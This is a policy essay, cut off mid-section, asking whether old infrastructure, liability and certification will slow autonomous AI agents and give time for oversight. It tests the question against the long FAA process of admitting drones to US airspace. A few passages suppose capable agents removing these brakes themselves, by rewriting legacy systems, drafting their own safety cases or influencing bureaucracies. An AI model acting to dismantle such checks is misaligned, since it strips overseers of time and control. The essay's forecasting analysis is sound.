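# Legacy infrastructure, liability and certification as a brake on autonomous AI agents: the evidence from drones

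## The argument and its five premises

New technologies usually come into routine use some years after someone first shows that they work. Part of the delay comes from the technology itself, which may be unreliable or expensive at first. The rest comes from older equipment that cannot accommodate it, laws that make somebody pay when it causes harm, and regulators who must approve its use. Forecasters disagree about how much these three obstacles will slow autonomous AI agents, and about whether a delay would give governments and companies time to learn to supervise them.

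Suppose a delivery drone can fly four miles to a customer's garden, steer around the trees and lower a parcel on a cable. Its operator is not allowed to send it, because the rules forbid flights out of sight of a person on the ground. Suppose also that an AI agent can read an insurance claim, check it against the policy and work out the payment. The insurer keeps its policies on a 1980s mainframe, which staff reach through a terminal, and the agent has no access to it. Both systems would work in a demonstration, but neither can be used for the job.

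An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting through software or machines, without a person approving each step. A system that opens a claim file, requests the missing invoice, decides the claim and pays it is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts a letter to the claimant is not. A legacy system is older infrastructure, still in use, whose designers assumed a condition that a new technology does not meet. The insurer's mainframe is a legacy system because its designers assumed a clerk at the keyboard. Airspace is one too, since its rules and equipment were developed around pilots on board. Integration means making a new technology work routinely alongside the existing users and rules of such a system, which is a separate task from making the technology work at all.

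A capability, its use and its effects on society therefore arrive at different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes these three stages. A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include it. Societal transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different events.

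Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Not all of that 69-year gap is expected delay, since the wording of such questions shifts the answers considerably. Still, many specialists seem to expect a long delay between a working system and an automated economy.

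The deployment lag is the time from a successful demonstration of a capability to its routine use in a given kind of deployment. Deployment here means any use for real work, including use inside the organisation that built the system. The lag varies by kind of deployment. A laboratory can start using a new model on its own code within days, while a hospital may take years to adopt the same model.

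### From delay to oversight

Five premises lead from the existence of obstacles to the hope that they will make AI agents safer.

1. Agents depend on infrastructure that people built for people, and this dependence delays their deployment. The premise fails if agents can work the clerk's terminal as the clerk does, or if firms can replace their old systems in months. Any lag would then have to come from somewhere else.
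2. Liability (the legal duty to pay for harm that a product or activity causes) and certification (formal approval, before use, that a product, operator or process meets a set standard) delay agents further. If insurers cover agents cheaply and most uses need no approval, old infrastructure has to carry the argument alone.
3. The delay covers the deployments that carry the most risk. Otherwise hospitals and insurers wait while laboratories, armies or criminals do not, and the public goes without the benefits for some years but still meets the dangers.
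4. Agents cannot quickly remove the obstacles themselves. If an agent can rewrite the mainframe's software and prepare the application for approval, then the lag for weak systems is a poor guide to the lag for strong ones, and protection is thinnest where capability is greatest.
5. People use the time to build oversight, that is, the ability of people and institutions to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. If they do not, the same dangers arrive later and find the same lack of preparation.

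Either old infrastructure or legal caution could produce some delay, so the argument needs only one of them. It also needs all of the last three premises: the delay must apply to the dangerous uses, agents must be unable to remove it, and someone must make use of the time. If each of these has an 80 percent chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only about 51 percent. The length of the delay also means little by itself. The net time for oversight matters more, and it equals the deployment lag minus the time needed to build working oversight, with both counted from the same date.

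### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known case for a long delay is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to have transformative effects too, but over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises, which may require changes to organisations, norms and laws. Each stage has its own limit on speed, and experience from the later stages feeds back into the earlier ones. The paper compares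 self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Both improved by acting, gathering data and acting again. But a car that learns on public roads can kill someone, so developers could expand trials only gradually, and the process took more than two decades. Much of the knowledge in an office is also unwritten, so agents may have to learn this way separately in each sector, or even in each firm.

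Their historical model is electrification. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, they note that electric dynamos did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from swapping steam for electricity until they redesigned the factory floor around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. The lag may be shorter today. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo examined 31 technologies in 139 countries and found that adoption lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. Even 15 years would be long compared with the timelines in most current forecasts of AI capability.

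Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim about safety-critical uses. In earlier work they had listed about 50 applications in which software predicts what individuals will do and helps decide their treatment, such as criminal risk scoring and the detection of child maltreatment. Most used simple regression models, which are decades old, and none used modern methods such as transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They attribute much of this to safety, because testers struggle to foresee how a complex model will behave in use. For example, the health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors large numbers of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing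 the model had been relying on diagnoses doctors had already made. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce this kind of caution, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that diffusion will remain slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

Together, this evidence supports the premises about infrastructure and law well, and partly supports the premise that the delay covers the riskiest deployments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will want to see a system perform in minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, and that the dangerous uses will therefore come last. But they exclude military AI, where the stakes are plainly high, from their analysis.

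*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up published in September 2025, gives their clearest answer to whether AI could remove these obstacles itself. It says that many of the limits on AI "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI cannot escape them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. The words "and should be" turn part of the forecast into a recommendation. The newsletter Second Thoughts, in *Lab vs. Life*, found the same mix in the original essay, which it reduced to a prediction that no fast path leads to AI general and intelligent enough to break the historical pattern, and a choice by people not to throw caution aside.

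Narayanan and Kapoor think slow deployment gives society many points at which to intervene, but they do not promise that anyone will use the delay well. They also regard the slow pace of regulation as a problem even if diffusion never speeds up. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they use slow diffusion to support their view of the labour market, but base their view of misuse on resilience, meaning defences spread across society rather than concentrated at a single chokepoint. A reader who infers safety from their forecast of slow adoption is therefore making an inference that Narayanan and Kapoor do not make.

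### The case that capable systems deploy themselves

Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion as one of three questions that divide forecasters of advanced AI. Those who expect slow diffusion point to regulatory approval, liability, organisational change and infrastructure, which take time however capable the AI is, and to political resistance from people whose jobs are at risk. Those who expect rapid diffusion reply that past technologies were passive, in that a dynamo could not redesign the factory, while a sufficiently capable AI system might adapt itself to an organisation's habits, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. They also expect firms and states that fear falling behind to speed up adoption. The review cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) for this view, and a 2023 model by Tom Davidson in which even partial automation of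 mental work speeds up later adoption.

The evidence in the review is mixed and now rather old. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in 2022, yet a study of the Danish labour market by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found minimal economic effects through early 2024. Slow integration would produce that result, but so would the early years of a technology that later transforms the economy, because firms first have to spend time and money reorganising. According to the review, such data probably cannot settle the dispute, which is about systems much more capable than the ones in the data.

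Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the user counts. "Deployment is not diffusion", they write in the *Guide*, where deployment means only that a capability has reached users in a product. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. What happened next is less helpful to their argument. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose the model automatically, because users no longer had to pick one from a menu. A hospital's approval process is harder to change than a menu, but some of what looks like social inertia in AI adoption may be awkward design, which developers can fix quickly.

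The most direct criticism of the essay came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, writing for the AI Futures Project, which produced the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), he argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious ones. A hospital had to buy the sepsis tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without any of these steps. Alexander cites a survey in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding that they should. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with American Medical Association figures showing that about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point in a year. The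 surveys asked different questions, and neither covers the systems of late 2026. Both concern doctors who consult an AI and then decide for themselves, so they reveal little about how soon a hospital would let an agent act alone, a question on which the essay's evidence about institutions is still important.

Alexander's objection is stronger on where the risk lies. In his account, the adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model at once. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that capabilities could advance quickly inside laboratories while the economy outside hardly changes, and that outsiders would then see little of the advance. They note that in February 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". A model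 that writes code and runs experiments for its own developer is already doing real work, and the obstacles that delay adoption by a hospital or an insurer barely affect it. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the speed of development matters less because AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it.

Whether agents can remove these obstacles themselves depends largely on the obstacle. Dealing with undocumented code, incompatible databases and application forms is mostly mental work, which a capable agent ought to speed up. A regulator's consent, a court's first ruling on who pays, and the hours of operation that prove a failure rate depend on other people or on the passage of time. Alexander suggests that superintelligent systems could overcome even these, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape, though he concedes that industrial uses face more barriers,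 especially where they need robots and refitted factories. The *Guide*, in turn, acknowledges in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each generation builds a better one.

Policymakers have to act before this dispute ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) finds that commercial deployment often lags behind capability, and that the lag varies widely. Coding assistants spread among software developers within one to four years of release. Small and medium-sized enterprises, which employ 60 percent of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and computing infrastructure to adopt AI, and may find integration too expensive. According to the report, rules that assume rapid deployment may come too early, and rules that assume slow adoption may not be enough to manage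 the risks.

### Why drones are a useful test

Forecasts about future agents are hard to check, but the US has already tried to fit aircraft with no pilot on board into a system designed for pilots. In 2012 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national air-safety regulator, to integrate unmanned aircraft into American airspace. That work was still incomplete in early December 2026.

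Drones match the argument in several respects. They can fly much of a route on their own, with a human supervising more than steering. They have to share air, radio frequencies and procedures with aircraft that carry people, so no company can deploy them widely by changing only its own equipment. The FAA can forbid a flight outright, and Narayanan and Kapoor name aviation as an industry that held AI to its existing safety standards and did not relax them to encourage adoption. Unlike most histories of technology, this one also has an official date, the statutory deadline, by which the legislature expected the job to be done, so the delay can be measured against a plan.

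Airspace is also about the most favourable setting for the argument, because it has a single regulator with broad powers, an old infrastructure and a public that fears crashes. If the delay there turned out to owe more to the price of drone delivery than to rules, or if the FAA had accomplished little over those years, the argument would be in doubt even in its best case. But long delays in the air would not prove that agents in an office must wait as long.

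The main difference is that a developer can copy software, whereas a company has to manufacture and maintain each drone and fly it over somebody's house. A developer can release an agent to millions of computers in a day, and many of its uses need no permit. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, reports in its *Economic Index* that 40 percent of US employees use AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and attributes this partly to AI running on digital infrastructure that people already have. However, people who have access to AI may not use it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Nor does copying an agent give it access to older systems. The insurer in the opening example could install a thousand copies of its agent, but they would still have no login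 to the mainframe.

A second difference is that no drone has ever drafted its own safety case, rewritten an air traffic control program or lobbied a legislature. The history of drones can therefore be used to test whether old infrastructure and certification cause delay, and whether regulators use the time that delay gives them, but not the premise that agents will be unable to remove the obstacles themselves.

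## How long drones waited for access to US airspace

The length of the wait depends on the kind of flight. In 2012 a hobbyist could fly a small drone over a field without asking the FAA. A photographer who wanted to sell pictures taken from the same drone had to wait until 2014 for the first individual exemptions and until 2016 for a general rule. A company that wants to fly a drone beyond its operator's sight still needs individual permission as of early December 2026. "Drone integration" therefore has no single date, and an overall figure for the delay would average waits ranging from zero to perhaps twenty years.

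### The 2012 Act and its deadline

Before Congress intervened, the FAA let unmanned aircraft fly only case by case. A police force or federal agency applied for a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization, which restricted its flights. A private company could apply for a special airworthiness certificate, usually an experimental one, and the FAA held that commercial flight without authorisation was illegal. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014), an audit for Congress, counted only about 300 active authorisations for public agencies and 20 certificates for private operators.

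Hobbyists often flew the same machines but were treated differently. In June 2013 the FAA fined someone for allegedly flying a drone commercially and recklessly. An administrative law judge ruled that the machine was a "model aircraft", which no binding FAA regulation covered, and the FAA appealed. Operators who wanted to fly drones commercially within sight were therefore waiting more for permission to charge money than for machines that could do the job.

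The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 was meant to end the case-by-case system. It contained 17 provisions on unmanned aircraft, each with a deadline. The FAA had to set up a programme at six test ranges by August 2012, send Congress a comprehensive plan by February 2013, issue a final rule for small drones by August 2014, and safely integrate civil unmanned aircraft by 30 September 2015. A final rule for all unmanned aircraft was due on 14 December 2015, almost eleven weeks after the integration it was supposed to govern. This order suggests that Congress set the dates more out of impatience than from a technical estimate of the work, so the years by which the FAA missed them partly reflect overoptimistic deadlines.

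By the time of the 2014 audit, the FAA had completed nine of the 17 provisions, most late, and its officials already knew they would miss the deadline for the small-drone rule. Some of the causes were technical. No mature system could detect and avoid other aircraft without a pilot on board, and government and industry had worked for more than nine years without agreeing on minimum performance standards.

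Much of the delay was administrative, however. The FAA had planned to publish a draft rule for small drones in June 2011 but still had not done so nearly three years later, mainly because of privacy concerns, according to its officials. The comprehensive plan was nine months late because the agencies involved had trouble coordinating it. The White House budget office required substantial revisions to the FAA's five-year roadmap. The FAA's new office for unmanned aircraft took well over a year to agree with the air traffic organisation on how to divide their responsibilities, and it wanted 20 more staff. The FAA said it could not direct research at the test ranges because Congress had ordered them without funding them. The first range opened in April 2014, fourteen months after the statutory date.

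The auditors concluded that it was uncertain "when and if" full integration would occur. The FAA replied that the Act required "safe – not full – integration". That reading made the deadline much easier to meet, because officials expected to have the small-drone rule, working test ranges and a ground-based system for detecting traffic by 2015. But the small-drone rule was not ready by the deadline of 30 September 2015, so the FAA missed it even on its own reading.

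Meanwhile the FAA let some companies fly under Section 333 of the Act, which allowed the Transportation Secretary to let particular drones operate without an airworthiness certificate. The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) dates the first of these exemptions to 2014. When the deadline passed a year later, the agency had granted more than 1,700, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FAA looks to 2016 for drone rules* (2015). Holders included companies in film, construction and real estate. They still complained, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FAA misses deadline for integration of civil drones into National Airspace Systems* (2015) describes the process as difficult and slow. A lawyer for press photographers objected that the FAA's guidance still did not let news organisations fly drones themselves and left them to use pictures taken by others.

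The general rule, Part 107, came in 2016, about two years after its statutory deadline. It lets businesses and public bodies fly drones of less than 55 pounds without an individual exemption if the operator keeps the aircraft in view and gives way to all other aircraft. This essentially ended the wait for users such as roof inspectors and wedding photographers. An amendment in 2021 allowed some flights over people and at night, and a companion rule that year required most drones to broadcast their identity and location.

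### Flying out of sight

Part 107 left out the flights that delivery companies and many inspection firms most wanted, which were those beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). On these flights, the operator cannot see the aircraft and so cannot check the air around it for other traffic. Operators can ask for a waiver, which is case-by-case permission to depart from a general rule.

A waiver can cover a large area but allow only a narrow use. In July 2022 Evergy, an electricity company, received one for the whole of Kansas, according to the FAA. It covered flights along the company's own transmission lines, below 300 feet, over sparsely populated land and outside controlled airspace. Evergy could inspect its lines without sending a person to follow the drone, but the waiver did not allow it to deliver parcels in a city such as Wichita.

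By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Commercial UAV News, a trade publication, cites a much larger figure from a 2025 Inspector General's report, which found that BVLOS approvals rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. That total includes approvals under air-carrier certificates and regulatory exemptions as well as waivers, so it does not measure how many operators had a waiver. Both series rise steeply, and case-by-case permission clearly became far more common before any general rule existed.

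A waiver was still hard to get. The industry's trade association, AUVSI, estimated that the FAA approved 19 percent of waiver applications in 2024, up from 9 percent in 2023. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows* reported that estimate and also that 203 of the 809 Part 107 waivers granted in 2024 were for BVLOS flights. AUVSI lobbies for a general rule, so it has a reason to stress the waiver system's failures, but GAO's auditors heard similar complaints. In GAO's *Drones* (2023), more than half of 15 industry stakeholders said that the FAA had not clearly communicated what it looked for in an application, and some had received conflicting answers from different FAA offices.

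The executive order *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2025), issued in June, gave the FAA 120 days to start using AI tools to speed up waiver reviews, for instance by finding similar past cases. The agency reports that it now processes Part 107 waivers faster and with less labour. The general rule, which needed agreement among pilots, drone companies and several parts of the government, moved much more slowly.

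Waivers were supposed to lead to that rule. From 2017 to 2020 the FAA ran a pilot programme with state, local and tribal governments. The pilot made progress but did not fully meet participants' expectations, according to HSToday's report on another audit by the Inspector General. The pilot's successor, BEYOND, began in October 2020 with four years to work toward flying under established rules instead of waivers. BEYOND had recorded 70,563 flights when its first phase ended in 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. Congress then extended the programme to 2029.

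The rulemaking started in 2021. An advisory committee reported in March 2022, and the FAA took almost three and a half more years to publish a proposal. In the FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024, Congress set new deadlines, with a proposal due by 16 September 2024 and a final rule 16 months after the proposal. The FAA missed the September deadline. The executive order of June 2025 then required a proposal within 30 days, by 6 July. The FAA published it a month late, on 7 August 2025. The proposed rule, known as Part 108, would replace individual waivers with a standing approval process for low-altitude BVLOS flight, including parcel delivery, farm work and aerial surveying.

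The executive order also asked for a final rule within 240 days, by 1 February 2026. The deadline was not firm, because the order added "as appropriate" and created no right that anyone could enforce in court. The FAA missed the deadline. In January 2026, it had reopened public comment on which aircraft must give way to which, and how pilots should make their aircraft electronically visible to drones.

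Congress set the deadline for the final rule at 16 months after the FAA published its proposal, so any delay in the proposal also delayed the deadline. If the FAA had published the proposal on time, in September 2024, the final rule would have been due in January 2026. It published almost eleven months late, which moved the deadline to 7 December 2026.

On 10 July 2026 the agency sent the final text to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations before publication, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026), written for a helicopter and vertical-flight association. Almost five months later, on 3 December, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under review and had not been published, four days before the deadline.

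The FAA does not seem to have become faster at writing drone rules. It planned to have a draft of the small-drone rule in 2011 and completed the rule about five years later, in 2016. Work on the BVLOS rule began in 2021, and about five years later the rule has still not been published, although Congress and the President both set dates for it and the agency had far more flight data than a decade earlier. The comprehensive integration strategy that GAO recommended in January 2023 was also unfinished in March 2026, with a revised draft under review in the Transportation Secretary's office.

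### The lag for each kind of operation

| Operation | Shown to work | Permitted case by case | Routine | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby flight within sight | Before 2012 | No permit needed | Before 2012 | None |
| Commercial flight within sight, under 55 lb | By 2011 | 2013–2014 | 2016 | About 5 years |
| BVLOS, for holders of a waiver or exemption | By 2020 | From 2016 | 2023, within the terms of each approval | About 3 years |
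| BVLOS, for any operator who meets a general standard | By 2020 | From 2016 | Not yet | About 6 years so far |
| Large unmanned aircraft in controlled airspace | By 2006 | By 2006 | Not yet | About 20 years so far |

These lags are only as accurate as their start dates, and there is no official record of when each kind of flight was first shown to work.

The lag for commercial flight within sight is counted here from 2011, when the FAA meant to publish its draft rule, because an agency that schedules a rule for an activity presumably thinks the activity feasible. Starting from the 2012 Act shortens the lag to four years, and starting from the fine of June 2013, which at least suggests that somebody was already flying for money, shortens it to three. The date of the first case-by-case permissions is also a little unclear. The FAA certified two models for work in the Arctic in July 2013, using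 a procedure designed for surplus military aircraft, and the broader exemptions followed in 2014. None of these choices moves the lag much outside three to five years.

The BVLOS dates are more debatable. By 2020 the FAA had finished its first pilot programme, which it credits with demonstrating real-world drone flights, and it gave 1,229 BVLOS approvals that year. A sceptic could reasonably want more evidence than approvals and pilot flights. The delivery company Zipline passed one million deliveries on four continents by April 2024, some of them under FAA waivers, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. The lag for a general rule is so far about two years and eight months if counted from that date, or ten years if counted from 2016, when Part 107 opened the way to waivers.

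A company could not lawfully show that BVLOS flight worked in the United States until the FAA let it try, which is why case-by-case permission comes before the demonstration in two rows of the table. The measured lag of six years probably understates the delay the rules caused, because someone might well have proved the capability earlier if the FAA had granted permission earlier.

The 20-year figure for large aircraft is the least secure. It counts from 2006, when US Customs and Border Protection was already operating one, but that aircraft crashed near a home in Arizona the same year, so it is generous to say the technology had been shown to work. Counting from the 2012 Act gives 14 years. One could also argue that at both dates large drones still lacked the ability that matters here, which is flying among ordinary traffic. When the FAA simulated four unmanned aircraft near small and medium-sized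 airports in 2012, they disrupted controllers' work so much that the study judged such operations not yet feasible. Controllers at one facility told the 2014 auditors that they always moved other aircraft out of a large drone's way. On this view, some of the 20 years was ordinary technical development, and only the rest was deployment lag.

Part 108 will not resolve airspace access for these aircraft. The rule concerns low altitudes, and FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* gives a maximum weight of 1,320 pounds, so it does not help a patrol aircraft at 20,000 feet. Even for smaller drones, flight in controlled airspace and at airports is still a research topic. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) lists both among the subjects of BEYOND's second phase. FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* says the agency "continues to work"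 toward full integration.

Even if the FAA published Part 108 tomorrow, the lag for routine BVLOS flight would probably grow by another year or more. The rule would make such flights legal in principle, but operators would still have to obtain approvals under it and the FAA would have to train inspectors. Industry officials who spoke to Aviation Week's *Waypoint* in November 2026 called the rule a starting point for commercial scale.

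### A growing fleet under slow rules

The number of drones grew quickly during the slow rulemaking. At the time of the 2014 audit, the FAA expected about 7,500 active unmanned aircraft in the country within five years. By 2017, a year after Part 107, the commercial fleet alone numbered 110,604, according to Airport Technology. That was nearly fifteen times the forecast, with two of the five years still to go.

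Roughly 424,000 drones were on the FAA's active Part 107 registry at the end of 2025, and cumulative registrations stood at 1.07 million, according to an FAA forecast quoted by the trade site Unmanned Airspace. In its previous forecast, made in 2025, the FAA had expected the commercial fleet to exceed one million by the end of that year, and GAO repeated that number in February 2026. The earlier figure appears to count every registration ever made, including those of drones that had since crashed or whose owners had let the registration lapse, so 424,000 is the better estimate of how many commercial drones were available to fly.

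By the lower figure, the fleet almost quadrupled between 2017 and 2025, if the two counts are comparable, but it was still below the 451,800 that the FAA had predicted for 2022. It grew by only 24,000 aircraft, or 6 percent, in 2025, and the FAA's central forecast is 5 percent growth a year, to 540,000 by the end of 2030. Perhaps most businesses that can use a drone within the pilot's sight already own one. Expired registrations could also hold the total down while sales continue. We can't tell from either explanation how large the fleet would be if BVLOS flight had been routine since 2020.

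The rules delayed flights beyond the operator's sight much more than other uses of drones, which is why there are 424,000 aircraft even though integration is eleven years overdue. In 2016 a firm could buy a quadcopter and photograph roofs with it the same week, as long as an employee stood nearby and watched. By 2025 more than 2,000 agricultural operators were flying drones. That year only seven drone operators held the air-carrier certificate that the FAA issues to companies carrying other people's goods for pay, and AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* counted just over 657 active waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

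This is partly encouraging for the argument about AI agents. The longest waits were for flights that no person watches directly and in which the equipment has to do more of the work, which is roughly where someone worried about autonomy would want them. The match is imperfect, because a drone within sight of its operator may also be flying itself. But the delay did not keep drones scarce while regulators prepared. Hundreds of thousands went into service for the kinds of flight already allowed, and their owners and makers had strong reasons to press for permission for the others. In 2015 a coalition led by AUVSI was already complaining to the FAA that American businesses were being held back, and ten years later a presidential order had the same aim of opening up access.

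AI agents could easily spread in the same way. An insurer that is not allowed to let an agent pay claims on its own can still have it draft every decision for a clerk to approve. The number of agents in use would then be a poor measure of how many act alone. After a few years of the clerk approving nearly everything, the insurer would see the clerk as an unnecessary expense.

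## Why airspace built for pilots slowed drones

The drone flights that waited longest were those with nobody nearby to watch for other traffic. Most pilots of small aircraft still avoid each other by scanning the sky and steering around any aircraft they spot, a practice called see-and-avoid. On a clear day, a private pilot can cross open country this way without speaking to a controller or carrying a transmitter. *Challenges in Close-Proximity Safe and Seamless Operation of Manned and Unmanned Aircraft* (Patrikar, Dantas et al., 2022) compares flying under these visual flight rules to driving a car. In poor weather, pilots follow instrument flight rules instead, and air traffic controllers keep them apart, mostly by voice radio. Under both sets of rules, somebody in the cockpit has to look or listen, and then act.

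### What a drone has to replace

A drone has no pilot on board, so equipment, software or a remote operator has to detect and avoid other aircraft, maintain a control link, respond safely if the link fails, and communicate with air traffic controllers.

Distant aircraft are hard to detect mainly because they are tiny in a camera image. Patrikar and colleagues, most of them roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that image-recognition software performed poorly on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Higher-resolution images would help, but the detectors of 2022 had to shrink them before processing, which discarded the extra detail.

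To avoid another aircraft, a drone must also predict where that aircraft will go. Turning left doesn't help if the other aircraft is about to turn the same way. Human pilots guess each other's intentions from the nearest runway, the weather, radio calls and local habit, because the written rules give only a rough guide. Patrikar and colleagues recorded traffic at a small airport near Pittsburgh to train software to make similar guesses.

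The control link adds a danger that aircraft with pilots on board do not have. *UAS in the Airspace* (Neto, Baum and colleagues, 2022) lists its failure among the new ways drones can put airspace into an unsafe state. A pilot on board can still see and steer if the radio fails, but a drone that loses its link has to follow a response its designers chose in advance, such as turning back, landing or carrying on. Landing might be harmless in an empty field but could kill someone on a motorway.

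In controlled airspace, a drone or its operator must also understand spoken instructions, which may be noisy, incomplete and full of specialised terms. Patrikar and colleagues described a demonstration where a human pilot announces a landing from the wrong end of a runway. An AI pilot hears this, works out which direction is preferable and announces its own plan in synthetic speech. The human changes direction, and the two coordinate their landings. Speech recognition has improved so much since 2022 that understanding radio calls is probably now one of the easier tasks to automate.

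Controllers' attention is harder to expand. Neto and colleagues explain that a controller can safely handle fewer aircraft as the workload rises, and that unfamiliar aircraft add to that workload. One study in their review suggested assigning specialist controllers to drones.

### A delivery drone meets a crop duster

Suppose a delivery drone is flying over farmland at 60 miles an hour, several miles from its operator, and a crop duster is coming toward it at 140. At a combined 200 miles an hour, they will cover a mile between them in 18 seconds. The crop duster isn't broadcasting its position, which is legal because it works at low altitude, outside the airspace where the FAA requires a transmitter.

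In its February 2026 review, GAO examined the equipment that might help. Its staff interviewed FAA officials and 24 stakeholders, including drone companies, pilots' associations and equipment makers. They also studied the BVLOS waivers the FAA had approved and visited drone operations near Dallas. The sample was not random, and GAO relied on people's experience with the equipment rather than testing it in flight.

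The most common equipment is Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with "ADS-B Out" finds its position by GPS and broadcasts it, along with its altitude and velocity, at least once a second. An "ADS-B In" receiver, on the drone or on the ground, picks up the broadcast. Radar updates a position only every 5 to 12 seconds. One drone company told GAO that its drones detect broadcasting aircraft a few miles away. Three miles would give the drone in this example 54 seconds of warning. But the crop duster doesn't broadcast, so the receiver can't detect it. The receiver would also miss a glider with no electrical system, or a police aircraft that has switched off its transmitter with permission.

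A camera needs no cooperation from the crop duster, and one manufacturer told GAO that cameras can be better than human observers at finding aircraft that are hard to see. But their range is limited. If the crop duster has a 50-foot wingspan and the camera spreads 2,048 pixels across a 90-degree view, the crop duster is about ten pixels wide from a mile away. It does not reach 32 pixels until it is 1,600 feet away, less than six seconds before the two would meet. Engineers can train software on smaller images or fit narrower lenses, though the drone would then need more cameras to cover the whole sky if its lenses were narrower. Cameras also work less well in clouds and darkness, and the software may mistake an aircraft for a bird.

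Microphones can pick up a propeller without a clear view of it, and software can compare the sound with a library of aircraft types. Wind and road traffic interfere, so a quiet farm is about the best place to use them. However, engine noise from a mile away takes more than four seconds to reach the drone, which is about a quarter of the time available, and it reveals only a general direction. Microphones also add weight, and a heavier drone does more damage if it hits something.

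Ground radar detects silent aircraft and works day and night, but its range can be short and operators cannot easily move it. A delivery company could cover the area around its depot, but it would have to install more radars to protect the drone along a longer route.

Groups representing private pilots and crop dusters told GAO that ADS-B In plus one of the other sensors would be safest. The FAA has approved each of these technologies for at least one operator, but most waivers rely on ADS-B In. Department of Transportation officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way to detect and avoid other aircraft. A waiver can partly make up for this by restricting where a drone flies, as Evergy's did in Kansas, but a general rule cannot depend so heavily on knowledge of one route.

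After a sensor detects the crop duster, the drone still has to get out of the way. Many systems leave that to the operator, who must notice the alert, choose a manoeuvre and send the command within the 18 seconds or less. Some drones steer away automatically, and one company has FAA approval for a system that does so using ADS-B In and microphones.

The crop duster's pilot is unlikely to do much better, since a small drone is hard to see from a cockpit. Most drones must broadcast an identity signal, called Remote ID, over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but its designers did not intend it for pilots. One research group told GAO that some Remote ID beacons can be detected far enough away to avoid a collision, while others that also meet the FAA's standards have only a fraction of that range. Part 108 would require anti-collision lights, which NAAA, the crop dusters' trade association, had wanted for 12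 years.

Collisions have been rare so far. By September 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board had attributed five of its 37 domestic drone investigations since 2006 to mid-air collisions with manned aircraft. But there have been relatively few flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so this record is a poor guide to the risk if they become routine.

### Why most drones may not broadcast

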